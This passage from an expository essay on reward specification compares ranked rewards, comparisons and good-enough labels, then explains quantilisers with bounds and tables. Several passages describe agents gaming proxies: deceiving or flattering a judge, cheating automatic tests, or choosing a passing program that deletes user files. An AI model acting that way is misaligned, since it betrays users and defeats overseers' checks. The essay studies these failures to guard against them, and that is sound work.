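| Discharge early | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4 |

Strict priority selects early discharge, and would do so even if comfort fell to zero. An agent that subtracts a penalty of 60 per recorded death from comfort scores treating patients to the end at 4.28 and early discharge at 3.4, so it treats them to the end. The weighted sum can take into account the dying patients' discomfort, which is evidence that something is wrong. Once the penalty exceeds 500, however, the weighted sum also wrongly selects early discharge.

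Suppose the true preferences put survival first and comfort second, and the agent may use any policy. The theorem on hackable proxies implies that a survival signal that is neither constant nor equivalent to true survival must rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. Even a perfect comfort signal cannot correct this. An error in the comfort signal affects only the ranking of policies that tie on survival. If the survival signal is correct, the designer can even leave comfort out and still have an unhackable proxy, because any policy that ranks higher on survival also ranks higher under the true preferences. The agent may then neglect comfort but will not sacrifice survival.

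Ranked rewards increase the damage from over-optimisation if the first priority is a learned reward model. The agent will sacrifice every lower priority for a slightly higher score, even one it gets by deceiving the judge. A KL penalty ranked below the reward only breaks ties, while one ranked above it keeps the policy at the reference model. The penalty can usefully limit optimisation only as a weighted term or a fixed limit, both of which require choosing a number.

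A tolerance gives some protection. In the hospital example, an agent that treats recorded death rates within half a percentage point as equal would choose the policy with more comfort. But this works only if the error in the recorded rates is smaller than the tolerance, and if the tolerance applies at every step, the small losses it allows can add up to a large loss in survival.

Strict priority is therefore easiest to justify when the first signal is a reliable check, such as whether a program has opened a network connection. Even then, the check has to cover every way the program could cause the harm. But the most important aims, such as a patient's long-term health, are often the hardest to measure.

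### What the data leave open

All three signals can be correct about everything in the data and still leave the agent's goal undetermined. For example, direct preference methods can favour a response that nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues show that this can happen when two judgements contradict each other about which of the other two responses is better. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever those two responses are equally likely, even if both have zero probability and the unjudged response has all of it, rather than 50% each.

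In another experiment, small neural networks were trained on a single comparison between two paths through a decision tree. DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the data. A separate reward model can also misjudge such paths, but new comparisons during training can correct it.

Good-enough labels do not rank the outcomes that pass. For example, two programs may pass every test even though one also deletes the user's files. Both get the same label, so the choice between them depends on the model's earlier training or on chance. If the designer adds a small reward for short programs, that reward determines the choice, even if the shorter program is the one that deletes files.

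A designer who ranks rewards doesn't need data on how much of one priority to trade for another, but can still leave a priority out. A forgotten aim has no influence, even as a tie-breaker, just as the kitchen has none in the cleaning robot's proxy reward.

Collecting more data of the same kind rarely fills these gaps, and it is hard to know in advance which other situations to include.

### Quantilisers

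Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires restricting the available policies, limiting optimisation, or giving up on optimising a reward. They list quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor introduced in *Quantilizers* (2016), among the alternatives. Quantilisers limit optimisation by changing how the agent uses the signal, and leave the signal itself unchanged.

A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions that the designer considers reasonably safe, such as the actions a human expert might take. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction $q$ (the top tenth if $q = 0.1$) and picks one of them at random, in proportion to its original probability. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser over the actions with nonzero base probability.

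No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any harm $c(a) \ge 0$, the expected harm is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c(a)]$$

This holds even if the designer has never thought of the harm and the proxy rewards it. Suppose one base action in a million is a disaster that gets the highest proxy score. A maximiser always chooses it. The next table shows what a quantiliser does, and how much proxy score it gains if the scores are approximately normally distributed.

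| Fraction kept, $q$ | Average gain in proxy score | Highest possible chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 standard deviations | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 standard deviations | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 standard deviations | 1 in 1,000 |

Keeping 100 times fewer actions almost doubles the gain but makes the disaster up to 100 times as likely. The gain is measured by the proxy, so the true improvement may be smaller.

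A limit on the KL divergence protects against rare disasters much less than a quantiliser does. A policy could raise the chance of disaster from one in a million to 1% with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ may have a KL divergence of up to 2.3, but it never makes the disaster more than ten times as likely.

Two familiar methods have similar guarantees. In best-of-$n$ selection, no response becomes more than $n$ times as likely as under the base distribution, since it can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ samples. If a program samples from the base distribution until an action passes a test, and 20% of base actions pass, no action becomes more than five times as likely. This is a quantiliser whose fraction is the share of base actions labelled good enough. A quantiliser needs only an ordering of actions, so it also works with comparisons or ranked rewards.

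The main drawback of a quantiliser is that it gives up improvements that are very rare in the base distribution. If only one plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ will almost never choose it. The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If one base action in a hundred is a disaster, $q = 0.01$ offers no protection.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If a harm requires one particular action at each of five steps, quantilising separately at each step with $q = 0.1$ can make the harm 100,000 times as likely. Applying the quantiliser once to the whole plan limits the factor to ten, but leaves the agent much less room to improve each step.

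A quantiliser can also violate a strict priority on safety. It carries no risk of disaster if the base distribution has none, but if the base risk is above zero, the quantiliser may increase it to get a better proxy score.

The table shows how each of the four failures changes with the signal, before any limit on optimisation.

| Failure | Ranked rewards | Comparisons | Good-enough labels |
|---|---|---|---|
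| Wrong trade-offs | Disappear between priorities, if the designer really wants strict priority | Remain, because consistency of choice replaces the size of a difference | Remain, because all failures count the same |
| Proxy diverges from the goal | Worse if the error is in the first priority | Remains, with or without a reward model | Remains when the test misses part of the goal |
| Influence over the judge or scoring | Worse if it raises the first-priority score | Remains: good evidence for flattery, disputed evidence for learned persuasion | Remains: flattery with human labels, cheating with automatic tests |
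| Undetermined goal | Exchange rates no longer matter, but forgotten aims have no influence | Behaviour outside the data stays open, especially with direct methods | The choice among passing outcomes stays open |
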